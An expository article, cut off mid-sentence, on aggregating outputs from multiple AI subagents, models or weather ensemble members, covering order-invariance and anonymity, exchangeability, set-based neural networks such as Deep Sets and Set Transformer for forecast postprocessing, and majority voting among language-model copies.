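# Combining the outputs of many AI subagents: when order and identity matter

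## What it means for a combined answer to ignore order or identity

Many AI systems put one question to several models, or to several copies of one model, and combine the outputs into a single answer. A reporter is the source of one such output. It may be a model, one of several sampled answers, a run of a weather forecast, or a subagent, which is an AI agent that another agent starts to do part of a job and report back. The orchestrator is the agent that splits the job, starts the subagents and receives their reports. The aggregator turns the reports into one output. It can be a simple vote count or something more opaque, such as another language model that reads all the reports and writes the answer.

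Reports reach an aggregator in some order, usually labeled with the names of the subagents that wrote them. Some aggregators give the same output regardless of the order or which subagent wrote which report. The output of others depends on order, identity, or both, sometimes by design and sometimes because nobody checked.

Suppose an orchestrator asks three subagents, A, B and C, whether a piece of code has a security flaw. It receives (A, yes), (B, no) and (C, yes), and it must give one answer.

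### Reordering the list and swapping the reports

The same three reports might have arrived as (B, no), (C, yes), (A, yes), perhaps because B finished early. Each subagent gives the same answer as before, and only the order differs. An aggregator is order-invariant if reordering the reports never changes its output. Papers on neural networks call this property "permutation invariance".

If the names stay where they were but the reports move between them, the list could become (A, no), (B, yes), (C, yes). There are still two "yes" reports and one "no", but A is now the dissenter instead of B. An aggregator is anonymous if such a swap never changes its output.

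In symbols, let $f$ be the aggregator, let $a_i$ be the name and $r_i$ the report in place $i$ of the list, and let $\sigma$ be any permutation of the places $1,\dots,n$. Order-invariance requires

$$f\big((a_1,r_1),\dots,(a_n,r_n)\big)=f\big((a_{\sigma(1)},r_{\sigma(1)}),\dots,(a_{\sigma(n)},r_{\sigma(n)})\big),$$

where name and report travel together. Anonymity requires

$$f\big((a_1,r_1),\dots,(a_n,r_n)\big)=f\big((a_1,r_{\sigma(1)}),\dots,(a_n,r_{\sigma(n)})\big),$$

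where only the reports travel. If the aggregator samples its output, as a language model usually does, the equals sign compares probabilities: "yes" must be equally likely on both sides.

Four simple aggregators show how the two properties come apart.

| Aggregator | Original: (A, yes), (B, no), (C, yes) | Reordered: (B, no), (C, yes), (A, yes) | Swapped: (A, no), (B, yes), (C, yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
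| Plain majority vote | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote in which B counts three times | no | no | yes |
| Chain: A and B keep to their own reports, C repeats the agent before it, and the last agent's answer stands | no | yes | yes |
| Whichever report comes first | yes | no | no |

A plain vote is both order-invariant and anonymous, because no permutation changes the tally. A vote weighted by name is order-invariant but not anonymous. A chain in which each agent reads the previous agent's output may be neither.

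The bottom row shows that a swap can change the answer even when the rule doesn't use names. The rule returns the first report on the list, and the swap puts a different report first. A failed swap is therefore good evidence of dependence on identity only if the aggregator is already known to be order-invariant. Otherwise, it is better to keep every report in place and exchange only the names, which gives (B, yes), (A, no), (C, yes). The first-report rule returns "yes" for this list, as it did for the original.

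If the reports have no names, the list is just (yes, no, yes). Only position then distinguishes one report from another, so reordering and swapping become the same operation.

### Anonymity in voting theory

The anonymity requirement comes from the theory of elections, in particular from May (1952), *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists it as one of May's four conditions on a rule that takes the votes $v_1,\dots,v_n$ to a group decision. Under this condition, the decision must stay the same if the votes change places. Each place in the list belongs to a particular voter, so a single permutation covers both tests above. Hansen (2009), in slides with the same title as May's paper, calls the condition "egalitarian" and gives an example that violates it, a majority vote in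 which individual 1 counts twice.

May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that satisfies four conditions. Besides anonymity, the rule must give a decision for every combination of votes, reversing every vote must reverse the decision (neutrality), and a vote that moves towards an alternative must never hurt it and must always break a tie in its favour (positive responsiveness).

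Three reporters can give eight combinations of "yes" and "no". A rule may assign "yes", "no" or a tie to each combination, so there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible rules. An anonymous rule can respond only to the number of "yes" votes, which takes four values, so anonymity removes most of the rules but still leaves $3^4 = 81$. Neutrality reduces the 81 to nine, and positive responsiveness leaves one. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that with more than two alternatives many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

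In an election, anonymity is needed for fairness, because no citizen's ballot should count more than another's. An orchestrator that asks its subagents about a security flaw needs a correct answer, and treating them equally matters only to the extent that it helps produce one, so the justification for anonymity has to be statistical.

### Counts, scores and groups of any size

When each report includes its subagent's name, an order-invariant aggregator in effect takes a set as input, since (A, yes) and (C, yes) are different items. Without names, a set drops duplicate votes. The set {yes, no, yes} is the same as {yes, no}, so a two-to-one majority becomes a tie. To keep the count, the aggregator needs a multiset, an unordered collection in which repeated items count separately, which in this case contains two "yes" votes and one "no".

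Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, proved that for a broad class of problems these counts are all that an order-invariant rule can use. Their theorem covers reports whose joint probability is the same in every order. For such reports, the distribution of an output $Y$ is unaffected by reordering if and only if

$$Y=f(\eta, M),$$

where $M$ records how often each report occurs and $\eta$ is random noise independent of the reports. A rule without randomness has no need of $\eta$. The rule may also use less than $M$. Write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and let the output be the largest number on the list. This rule raises the alarm at a single "yes" and is perfectly order-invariant, but it cannot tell one "yes" from two.

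Some aggregators compute an output for each report, such as a confidence score, before they produce one answer. That step should be equivariant rather than invariant, which means that reordering the reports reorders the outputs in the same way, so each score stays with its report. For example, scoring each report by the share of reporters who agree with it gives (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) for the original list and (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) for the reordered one. Bloem-Reddy and Teh show that in every deterministic step of this kind, each output depends only on its own report and on the counts of all the reports. If a designer stacks several equivariant steps and ends with an invariant one, the whole aggregator is order-invariant.

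Under equivariance, two identical reports without names must receive identical outputs. An orchestrator that wanted exactly one of the two "yes" subagents to double-check its work would therefore need something outside the reports, such as a name or a coin toss, to choose between them. *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) describes a relaxed property, multiset-equivariance, which leaves open the order of the outputs for duplicate inputs.

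The number of reports also varies. Subagents crash or time out, and an orchestrator may start three of them today and thirty tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard definition ties an aggregation rule to one fixed group, so majority rule for two people and majority rule for three count as different rules. An orchestrator needs a rule that works for any group size. Kimura and colleagues use a definition of permutation invariance that allows for this, since it applies to lists of any length.

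A network that had to learn a separate function for each input length would be impractical. According to Bloem-Reddy and Teh, the usual remedy is to encode each report separately and then pool the encodings with a symmetric operation such as a sum or a maximum. In a running tally, for example, a late "yes" from a fourth subagent adds one to the count without anyone rereading the other three reports. But networks that also compare items in pairs or larger groups have tended to do better on tasks that depend on relations between the items.

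### When the evidence itself has no order

Order-invariance and anonymity are properties of aggregators. Whether an aggregator should have them depends on whether the reports are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same under every reordering. For example, (yes, no, yes) must be as probable as (no, yes, yes) or (yes, yes, no).

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe this as a judgment that the labels of the observations "do not matter". The judgment is about what someone knows, not about the physical process. Their example is an urn of balls of two colours in unknown proportion. A person who draws from it at random has no reason to think that the order of the colours is informative, so they predict the next draw from the counts alone.

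Exchangeable reports can still depend on each other. De Finetti's theorem shows that an exchangeable sequence that could continue forever has the same probabilities as one made by picking a distribution at random and then drawing every report independently from it. Since nobody knows which distribution was picked, each report is evidence about the next. Ten copies of one model with a shared blind spot can be exchangeable and still all be wrong together. This is an example of correlated errors, which are mistakes that reporters make together more often than independence would predict. Exchangeability therefore justifies ignoring the order of the reports, but not trusting an answer because many reports agree on it.

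The two-stage picture can fail for a small group. Suppose an orchestrator randomly assigns two of its three subagents to argue "yes" and one to argue "no". The reports are exchangeable, but any two of them have a correlation of −1/2, and Bloem-Reddy and Teh note that negative correlation is impossible in an infinite exchangeable sequence.

There is a subtler trap. Reports can be exchangeable among themselves while one reporter is plainly better than another. Suppose that the true answer is "yes" half the time, that A is always right, and that B tosses a coin. All four pairs of reports then turn up equally often, and no study of the reports alone could tell A from B. The best policy is nevertheless to copy A. What an aggregator needs is exchangeability given the truth: among the questions whose answer is "yes", every reordering of the reports must be equally probable, and likewise among those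 whose answer is "no". Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{yes}\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)\;\propto\;P(\text{yes})\,P(r_1,\dots,r_n\mid \text{yes}),$$

and neither factor on the right changes when the reports change places. If the index $i$ stands for a place in the list, this justifies order-invariance. If it stands for a particular reporter, it justifies anonymity. Checking the condition takes a record of correct answers as well as a pile of reports.

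Between full exchangeability and none there is a middle case, which statisticians call partial exchangeability. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) illustrates it with exam results: students may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools. For two groups with results $x$ and $y$, the condition is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_m;\,y_1,\dots,y_n)=p(x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(m)};\,y_{\tau(1)},\dots,y_{\tau(n)}),$$

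with a separate permutation for each group. Order is irrelevant here so long as each observation keeps its group, and full exchangeability is the special case that ignores the groups, as *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) explains.

Model families are a natural candidate for this treatment. If A and C are two runs of one model and B comes from another developer, swapping A's and C's reports should not change the combined answer, but swapping A's and B's might. The aggregator should then keep one tally per family. Ten reporters, five from each of two families, can produce 1,024 combinations of "yes" and "no" reports if the aggregator tracks who sent each one. Separate tallies reduce these to 36 cases, and a single tally reduces them to 11.

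A stronger assumption is that the groups are also exchangeable with one another. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) discusses this hierarchical exchangeability, which is still weaker than full exchangeability of all the individual observations. Under it, the combined answer could depend on whether five "yes" reports came from the same family, but not on which family it was, and the 36 cases would shrink to 21.

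Ignoring order or identity is useful in practice because it merges cases, leaving less to learn from the same data. Bloem-Reddy and Teh cite work by Chan and colleagues (2018) on a neural network that processes the genetic data of a group of individuals. Building permutation invariance into the network made training faster and raised its accuracy on test data. Merging cases is only worthwhile, though, if they call for the same answer.

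The question for any actual group of reporters is therefore whether order or identity carries information about the truth or only introduces error. Often either is possible. The subagent that reports last may have seen a test result that the others lacked, or it may only benefit from position bias, the tendency of a language model to weight an item more or less because of its place in the input. B's name may indicate a long record of correct answers, or the aggregator may defer to B only because it has the name of a well-known model.

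## Neural networks that read a weather ensemble as a set

Because a weather centre never knows the exact state of the atmosphere, it runs its simulation many times from slightly different starting states, often with small random changes to the simulated physics as well. The forecasts together form an ensemble, and each run is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) computes 51 members on a global grid, according to *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026), and since July 2025 it has also run an AI system that produces ensembles. Each member is a reporter, and the task is to combine all their forecasts into one probability distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's noon temperature at a particular station.

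Raw ensembles have systematic errors, so counting runs is not enough. A simulation may be too warm in every valley, and its runs usually lie too close together. *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks* (Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) examined wind-gust forecasts for Germany, six hours ahead. Intervals from the raw ensemble that should have contained about 90% of the observed gusts contained 43%. Meteorologists correct such errors by postprocessing. They fit a statistical model to past forecasts and the observations that followed, then apply it to new ensembles. The corrected forecasts should be as narrow as possible while staying calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

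The members of a typical ensemble are exchangeable. *Calibration of medium-range metocean forecasts for the North Sea* (2025) explains what this means for an ensemble of 50. Member 7 of today's forecast is no more closely related to tomorrow's member 7 than to tomorrow's member 12. A regression with a separate coefficient for each member would therefore make no sense, and the North Sea model uses only the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, which don't depend on the order of the members.

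Most postprocessing has worked this way, and it discards a lot of information. If half the runs take a storm over Hamburg and the other half take it out to sea, the mean is a moderate wind that no run predicted. A network that reads every member might recognise the two scenarios, but it would have to ignore how the members are numbered. An ordinary network can't do that because it has a separate weight for each input position.

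### Deep Sets: encode each run, add, decode

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed the standard solution:

$$f(S)=\rho\Big(\sum_{s\in S}\phi(s)\Big).$$

The same encoder $\phi$ turns each member into a vector. The network adds the vectors, so their order doesn't affect the result. The decoder $\rho$ then computes the output from the sum. In practice $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both neural networks trained together, but a simple encoder can be written by hand.

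Suppose that five runs forecast temperatures of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 °C, and let $\phi(x)=(1,x,x^2)$. The five vectors and their sum are

$$(1,0.9,0.81)+(1,0.8,0.64)+(1,0.8,0.64)+(1,0.3,0.09)+(1,0.2,0.04)=(5,\;3.0,\;2.22).$$

The first entry is the number of runs. Dividing the second entry by the first gives the mean, 0.6 °C. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, $2.22/5-0.6^2=0.084$, so the standard deviation is about 0.29 °C. The usual summary of an ensemble, its mean and standard deviation, is therefore a special case of Deep Sets with a very simple encoder.

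Both runs at 0.8 °C contribute to the sum, so the method works on multisets, despite its name. Some versions average the vectors instead of adding them. The first entry is then always 1 and no longer shows the number of runs. But the average of 51 vectors is about as large as the average of 11, which helps if a network has to work with ensembles larger than those in its training data.

To test Deep Sets on longer inputs, Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up at most ten digits and then gave them as many as 100. Deep Sets stayed accurate on much longer inputs than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. The test favours Deep Sets because the right answer is itself a sum. Small errors also accumulate in a sum. Even a good classifier misreads about 1% of handwritten digits, so when the inputs were images of these, a group of 50 had a 40% chance of containing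 at least one misread digit.

The same paper derives the form that an equivariant layer, with one output per member, must take. An ordinary layer that takes five numbers to five numbers has 25 weights. Equivariance reduces these to two free weights, one for the member's own value and one for the sum over all members. With 51 members, it reduces the number of free weights from 2,601 to two.

### How long the summed vector must be

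The three sums in the example don't determine the ensemble. Five runs at 1.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 °C also give (5, 3.0, 2.22), because they are the mirror image of the first five around the mean of 0.6. No decoder could tell the two ensembles apart from these sums, even though three runs exceed 0.5 °C in the first and only two do in the second. Adding a fourth entry, $x^3$, separates them, because its sum is 1.788 for the first ensemble and 1.884 for the second.

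Zaheer and colleagues proved that every order-invariant function has the form $\rho(\sum\phi)$ if the possible inputs are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In their proof, $\phi$ needs to output only one number, $\phi(x)=4^{-c(x)}$, where $c(x)$ is the number assigned to input $x$. Written in base 4, the sum has a 1 in the $n$-th place after the point exactly when input number $n$ is in the set. The decoder $\rho$ recovers the set from these digits and looks up the answer. This encoding fails when inputs can repeat, because four copies of input 2 have the same sum as one copy of input 1. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) extended the proof to finite collections with repeated inputs.

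The theorem applies to the numbers a computer can store, since there are only finitely many of them, but its encoding is useless in practice. Temperatures between −50 and 50 °C, to one decimal place, can take 1,001 values. The last of them would contribute $4^{-1001}$ to the sum, which is less than $10^{-602}$, and standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. A working decoder would have to respond to extremely small differences in the sum. Neural networks with the usual activation functions compute continuous functions, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. Wagstaff and colleagues therefore asked what is possible if $\phi$ and $\rho$ must both be continuous.

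In that case, the summed vector needs at least $M$ entries to represent every continuous order-invariant function of $M$ real numbers exactly, and $M$ entries are enough. The proof uses the maximum. Suppose that a network of this form returns the highest temperature in any group of up to five runs. Given the sum for the five runs above, $\rho$ returns 0.9. Subtracting $\phi(0.9)$ leaves the sum for the other four runs, from which $\rho$ returns 0.8. Three more rounds recover the rest of the list. The sum therefore determines all five temperatures, and by a theorem of topology, no continuous function can encode five independent numbers in fewer than five without giving some different inputs the same code.

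Approximation is a different matter. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, show that a single entry approximates the maximum as closely as one likes. The encoder is $\phi(x)=e^{ax}$ and the decoder takes the logarithm and divides by $a$:

$$\max(S)\;\le\;\frac1a\log\sum_{x\in S}e^{ax}\;\le\;\max(S)+\frac{\log M}{a}.$$

A large $a$ makes the highest temperature dominate the sum. For the five runs, $a=10$ gives 0.955 °C and $a=100$ gives 0.900001 °C. A large $a$ also produces very large numbers, and $e^{90}$ already exceeds the range of 32-bit arithmetic.

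Other functions can't be approximated this way. One sorts the temperatures from highest to lowest, then alternately adds and subtracts them, so the five runs give 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. Wagstaff and colleagues proved that if the summed vector has even one entry too few, the worst-case error for this function is, up to a constant, no smaller than that of a fixed answer that ignores the data. A program that sorts its inputs first can compute this function easily.

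For an ensemble of 51 temperatures, the guarantee therefore requires a vector with at least 51 entries. This is a reason to lengthen the vector as the group grows, but not to use exactly 51 entries, because the mean needs far fewer and a longer vector may well be easier to train. A sufficient length also doesn't ensure that training will find the right $\phi$ and $\rho$.

### Letting the members interact

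Summing gives every encoded member the same weight. PointNet, a network for three-dimensional shapes, instead takes the maximum of each entry across the encodings. Kimura and colleagues conclude from their survey that the behaviour of such networks is sensitive to this choice. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on a toy problem where the network had to return the largest number in a set. The average error was 2.13 when the network averaged the encodings, 1.90 when it added them and 0.14 when it took their maximum.

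It isn't always clear in advance which operation suits a problem. In attention pooling, the network learns how much weight to give each member. In its simplest form, the pooled vector is

$$\sum_i w_i\,v(x_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k(x_j)}},$$

where $k$ and $v$ are learned functions of a member and $q$ is a learned vector, the "seed". Members whose $k(x_i)$ matches the seed receive more weight. If the match in the temperature example happened to be $10x$ and $v(x)$ were simply $x$, the run at 0.9 °C would receive a weight of 0.57, the two at 0.8 °C would receive 0.21 each, and the two cold runs together would receive about 0.002. The pooled value would be 0.86 °C, against a plain mean of 0.6. The weights depend only on what each run forecasts, so the result is still the same in any order. On the toy problem, a network with attention had an error of 0.21,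 close to that of the network with the maximum built in.

The Set Transformer also applies attention before pooling. This layer compares each member's encoding with all the others and updates it with a weighted average of them. The layer is equivariant, so adding attention pooling at the end makes the whole network order-invariant. Lee and colleagues proved that the network can approximate any order-invariant function. Its design comes from the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) notes that it leaves out the positional encoding, which marks each item's position in an ordinary transformer.

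Interaction helps when the meaning of one report depends on the others. Wagstaff and colleagues give the example of judging a set of ingredients, where an encoder that processes one ingredient at a time can rate garlic and vanilla but can't detect that they clash. In an ensemble, a run's updated encoding could record how many other runs resemble it, and pooling could then separate the three runs near 0.8 °C from the two near 0.25 °C. Deep Sets can in principle do the same, since a long enough sum contains the whole list, but the decoder would have to compute all the relations from that sum.

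Comparing every pair takes little computation for 51 members, which make 2,601 pairs, but ten thousand reports would make 100 million. *Set Transformer*, by Lee and colleagues, reduces this with a small number of learned "inducing points", which first gather information from all the members and then pass it back. With 16 of them, ten thousand reports need two rounds of 160,000 comparisons. Researchers still use this design. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) uses it to summarise graph data and explains that the number of seeds determines how many summaries of the set it produces.

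Deep Sets and attention both belong to a wider family of methods called Janossy pooling, which Wagstaff and colleagues credit to Murphy and colleagues (2019). Janossy pooling takes any function that depends on order, applies it to the list in every possible order and averages the results, which makes the result order-invariant. Using every order quickly becomes impractical, because five reports have 120 orders and 51 have more than $10^{66}$. One can instead average over a random sample of orders and accept approximate invariance, or apply the function only to small groups of members. Groups of one give Deep Sets, and groups of two give something close to self-attention.

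### Every member against the mean and spread

Höhlein and colleagues tested whether reading the whole ensemble improves real forecasts. Their wind-gust data came from 175 German stations and a 20-member ensemble, with forecasts 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. They fitted the models to forecasts from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 2016. The temperature data covered 117 stations in central Europe, with forecasts one, three and five days ahead. Its training ensembles had 11 members, and its test ensembles had either 11 or 51.

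The simplest benchmark, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), computes the forecast distribution from the mean and standard deviation by a nearly linear formula, fitted separately for each station and month. A stronger benchmark, the distributional regression network (DRN), is a neural network that receives the mean and standard deviation of the target variable, the ensemble means of other weather variables, and information about the station and the day of the year. The researchers compared these benchmarks to a Deep Sets network with attention pooling and a Set Transformer, which both received every member's value for every variable (61 variables for wind gusts and 28 for temperature). To reduce the role of chance in training, they trained 20 networks of each kind, combined the forecasts of ten drawn at random, and repeated the draw 50 times.

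They compared the methods by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the observed value. For an ensemble $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and an observation $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1N\sum_{k}|x_k-y|-\frac1{2N^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|x_k-x_l|.$$

The first term is the average error of the members, and the second is a credit for their spread, which is subtracted from the first. If the thermometer shows 0.7 °C after the five forecasts in the earlier example, the average error is 0.26 °C, the credit is 0.152 °C and the score is 0.108 °C. A lower score is better, and for a single forecast the score is the absolute error.

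The scores below are in metres per second for wind gusts and degrees for temperature. The networks in the last three columns output the same type of distribution, so they differ mainly in how they read the ensemble.

| Test data | Lead time | Raw ensemble | EMOS | DRN (mean and spread) | Deep Sets | Set Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind gusts, 20 members | 6 h | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
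| | 12 h | 1.26 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | 18 h | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Temperature, 11 members | 24 h | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | 72 h | 1.28 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | 120 h | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Temperature, 51 members | 24 h | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| | 72 h | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | 120 h | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

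Any postprocessing helps a great deal, and a neural network with extra weather variables improves further on EMOS. Reading every member adds almost nothing. The largest gain over DRN is 0.02 degrees, for the Set Transformer on one-day temperature forecasts with 51 members, and the other differences are at most 0.01 in either direction.

Höhlein and colleagues tried pooling with averages, extremes and attention, and found that this choice was also "of minor importance". It mattered in the toy problem because the answer was the maximum itself, which averaging the encodings hid. A temperature distribution depends mainly on where most of the runs lie, which any of these operations can convey.

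To find out what information the set networks used, the researchers shuffled parts of the input and measured how much accuracy was lost. They first took one weather variable and swapped its ensembles between forecasts at random, which made the scores worse. They then sorted the forecasts into 100 bins by that variable's ensemble mean and swapped ensembles only within each bin. This second shuffle roughly preserves the mean and scrambles everything else, so any accuracy it recovers can be attributed to the mean. For many of the supporting variables, it recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. For the variable being forecast, no single statistic was enough to restore full accuracy, so the networks did use finer details of that ensemble, at least for wind gusts and short-range temperatures. For temperature, the mean became more informative at longer lead times.

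This makes the near-tie in the scores harder to explain, and Höhlein and colleagues call it "baffling". They suggest that there may have been too little data, or the ensembles may have been too small, for a network to learn reliable patterns from the finer details. Alternatively, the simulations may not produce meaningful details, so that the shape of an ensemble beyond its centre and width contains little information about the weather. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They recommend set networks mainly for discovering which properties of an ensemble matter, after which a model that needs less computation can use those properties alone.

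### Correcting members together or one at a time

Reading the ensemble as a set has not become the standard method in more recent work. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* describes methods ranging from small networks that take only the ensemble forecasts as input to designs with several stages. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) compares a simple network, a graph network and a transformer, each trained to predict the centre and width of a distribution by minimising the CRPS. The graph network and the transformer are used to model relations between places, not between ensemble members.

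Systems that return a corrected ensemble instead of a distribution also use attention between members. Their output has as many members as the input, and forecasters can use it wherever they used the raw ensemble. One such system, PoET, corrects each member using information from all the others. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, tested it at ECMWF on weekly mean temperatures up to six weeks ahead. When trained on nine members, PoET produced ensembles whose spread was about 20% larger than their typical error, although the two should be equal. The spread was 2.8 times the error when it was trained on three. PoET's training score nevertheless looked better than that of a reliable alternative.

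The fault comes from combining attention with the score. The ordinary CRPS is biased for small ensembles and gives better scores to overconfident ones, so researchers often train with an adjusted version that divides the second sum by $2N(N-1)$ instead of $2N^2$. For the five temperatures, this raises the credit for spread from 0.152 to 0.19 and lowers the score from 0.108 to 0.07. The adjustment is correct if the members are independent draws from one distribution. Attention passes information between members, so they are no longer independent, and training can then lower the score without improving the forecast.

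Roberts demonstrates this with an ensemble that needs no correction. The members and the observation are draws from the same normal distribution, and a linear rule can rescale the ensemble mean by a factor $b$ and each member's distance from the mean by a factor $c$. The right choice is $b=c=1$. With ten members, minimising the adjusted score gives $b=0.91$ and $c=1.23$, and the spread becomes 24% too large, yet the expected score falls from 0.564 to 0.556. With three members, $c$ is 2.37 and the score falls to 0.446. The distortion shrinks as the ensemble grows, so results with nine members are a poor guide to performance with 100. In the real data, PoET seemed to improve forecasts of departures from the seasonal norm in weeks two to six when tested with nine members, but with 100 members those forecasts were apparently worse than uncorrected ones.

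This failure comes from a training objective that assumes independence, not from the order of the members. Attention between members is equivariant and PoET treats every member alike, but equivariance doesn't prevent the problems that such an objective causes. The networks of Höhlein and colleagues avoided this problem because they output a single distribution rather than corrected members that could depend on one another. They still outperformed EMOS when the ensemble grew from 11 members to 51, though their calibration was somewhat worse than in the other tests.

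The alternative in Roberts corrects each member separately, applying the same attention mechanism across the weeks of that member's forecast rather than across members. Weeks have an order, and the first is easier to predict than the second, so the network also receives the lead time as an input. Training on three or nine members gave nearly identical results, as did applying the network to nine or 100. Most of the benefit came from removing systematic temperature errors. With those errors set aside, the gains were limited and first-week forecasts became slightly worse.

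*CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) also corrects members one at a time, with an image-processing network. The researchers trained it on the control forecast, a single perturbed member or the ensemble mean, and the corrected ensemble was nearly the same each time. They suggest that the network mainly removes errors that all members share, such as those caused by coarse terrain in the simulation. This would also help explain why reading the members together adds so little, because shared errors show up in comparisons with past observations but not in comparisons between members.

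### When the members are not interchangeable

All of this assumes that a member's identity carries no information, which isn't always true. The 20 wind-gust members in the study by Höhlein and colleagues came from four groups, each with a slightly different simulation configuration, so members of different groups are not strictly exchangeable. The researchers judged the groups similar enough to ignore the difference, and the good calibration of the resulting forecasts gives no reason to think they were wrong.

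The problem is more serious in an ensemble that mixes different weather models. Suppose model A is usually 2 °C too warm and model B has no bias. If A forecasts 12 °C and B forecasts 10 °C, the corrected forecasts are both 10 °C. If A forecasts 10 °C and B forecasts 12 °C, the corrected forecasts are 8 °C and 12 °C, so the models disagree widely. An anonymous network receives the same two numbers in both cases. It can get the average right, which is 10 °C either way, but it has to give both cases the same uncertainty.

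Deep Sets can use the missing information without any change to its formula. Each item becomes a pair, the forecast and the name of its model, and the encoder can give each model its own part of the vector:

$$\phi(x,A)=(1,x,x^2,0,0,0),\qquad \phi(x,B)=(0,0,0,1,x,x^2).$$

The sum then contains a separate count, mean and variance for each model, which suits members that are only partially exchangeable. The network is still order-invariant.

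Members that aren't exchangeable also complicate evaluation. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 200-member ensemble with a 10-member ensemble from ECMWF. The adjusted CRPS normally corrects for the difference in size, but it assumes that members are exchangeable, and the 200 members aren't. The researchers therefore reduced the larger ensemble to ten quantiles and scored those, because quantiles preserve the shape of the distribution better than ten members picked at random.

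A network that uses model labels has to learn a separate correction for each model, and a model that joined the ensemble last month has hardly any past forecasts for the network to learn from.

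## Equal votes among many copies of a model

A mixed weather ensemble needs model labels because its models err in different ways. Copies of one language model that answer the same prompt differ only by chance, so a copy's name and its place in the list contain no information about the truth. The obvious way to combine their answers is therefore to give each copy one vote. This practice goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which a language model answers the same question several times, and its reasoning varies because it samples its words at random. The most common answer becomes the final one.

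### A million moves, one per agent

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to a very long task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models working alone had solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

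Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle at any size. They wanted to know how long language models can follow instructions without a mistake, so every prompt contained the strategy. On every other turn, the smallest disk moves one peg clockwise. On the turns in between, the agent must find the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place.

MAKER assigns each move to a new agent. The agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns one move and the resulting position. The next agent starts from that position without the earlier history. Short prompts keep the agents focused, but later agents cannot detect earlier mistakes, so each move must be correct before the next one begins.

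MAKER gives the same step to several agents and counts identical answers, where both the move and the new position must match exactly. It accepts the first answer that leads every other answer by $k$ votes, with $k=3$ in the main experiment. The votes on a single move are interchangeable, although the moves themselves must be made in order.

Before counting votes, MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or has the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that agents that made an early mistake tended to repeat the same reasoning. In one example, an agent treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, went over the same points several times and finally picked one of the three. It reached the limit of 2,048 tokens before it had finished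 writing out the new position. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. The researchers chose it by estimating what the whole run would cost with each model, based on its price and error rate. The cheaper gpt-4.1-nano would have needed more votes, and the more accurate o3-mini cost more per answer. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Three votes settled most steps, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially with each further round.

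*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) later applied voting on single steps to computing an MD5 hash, a short code produced from data by a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic. One language model kept track of the calculation over 196 calls and passed each operation to a worker model, which answered three times. The system kept the majority answer and ran another round if there was a tie.

### How far a small lead goes

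The simplest vote has a fixed number of reporters. If $n$ independent reporters (with $n$ odd) are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

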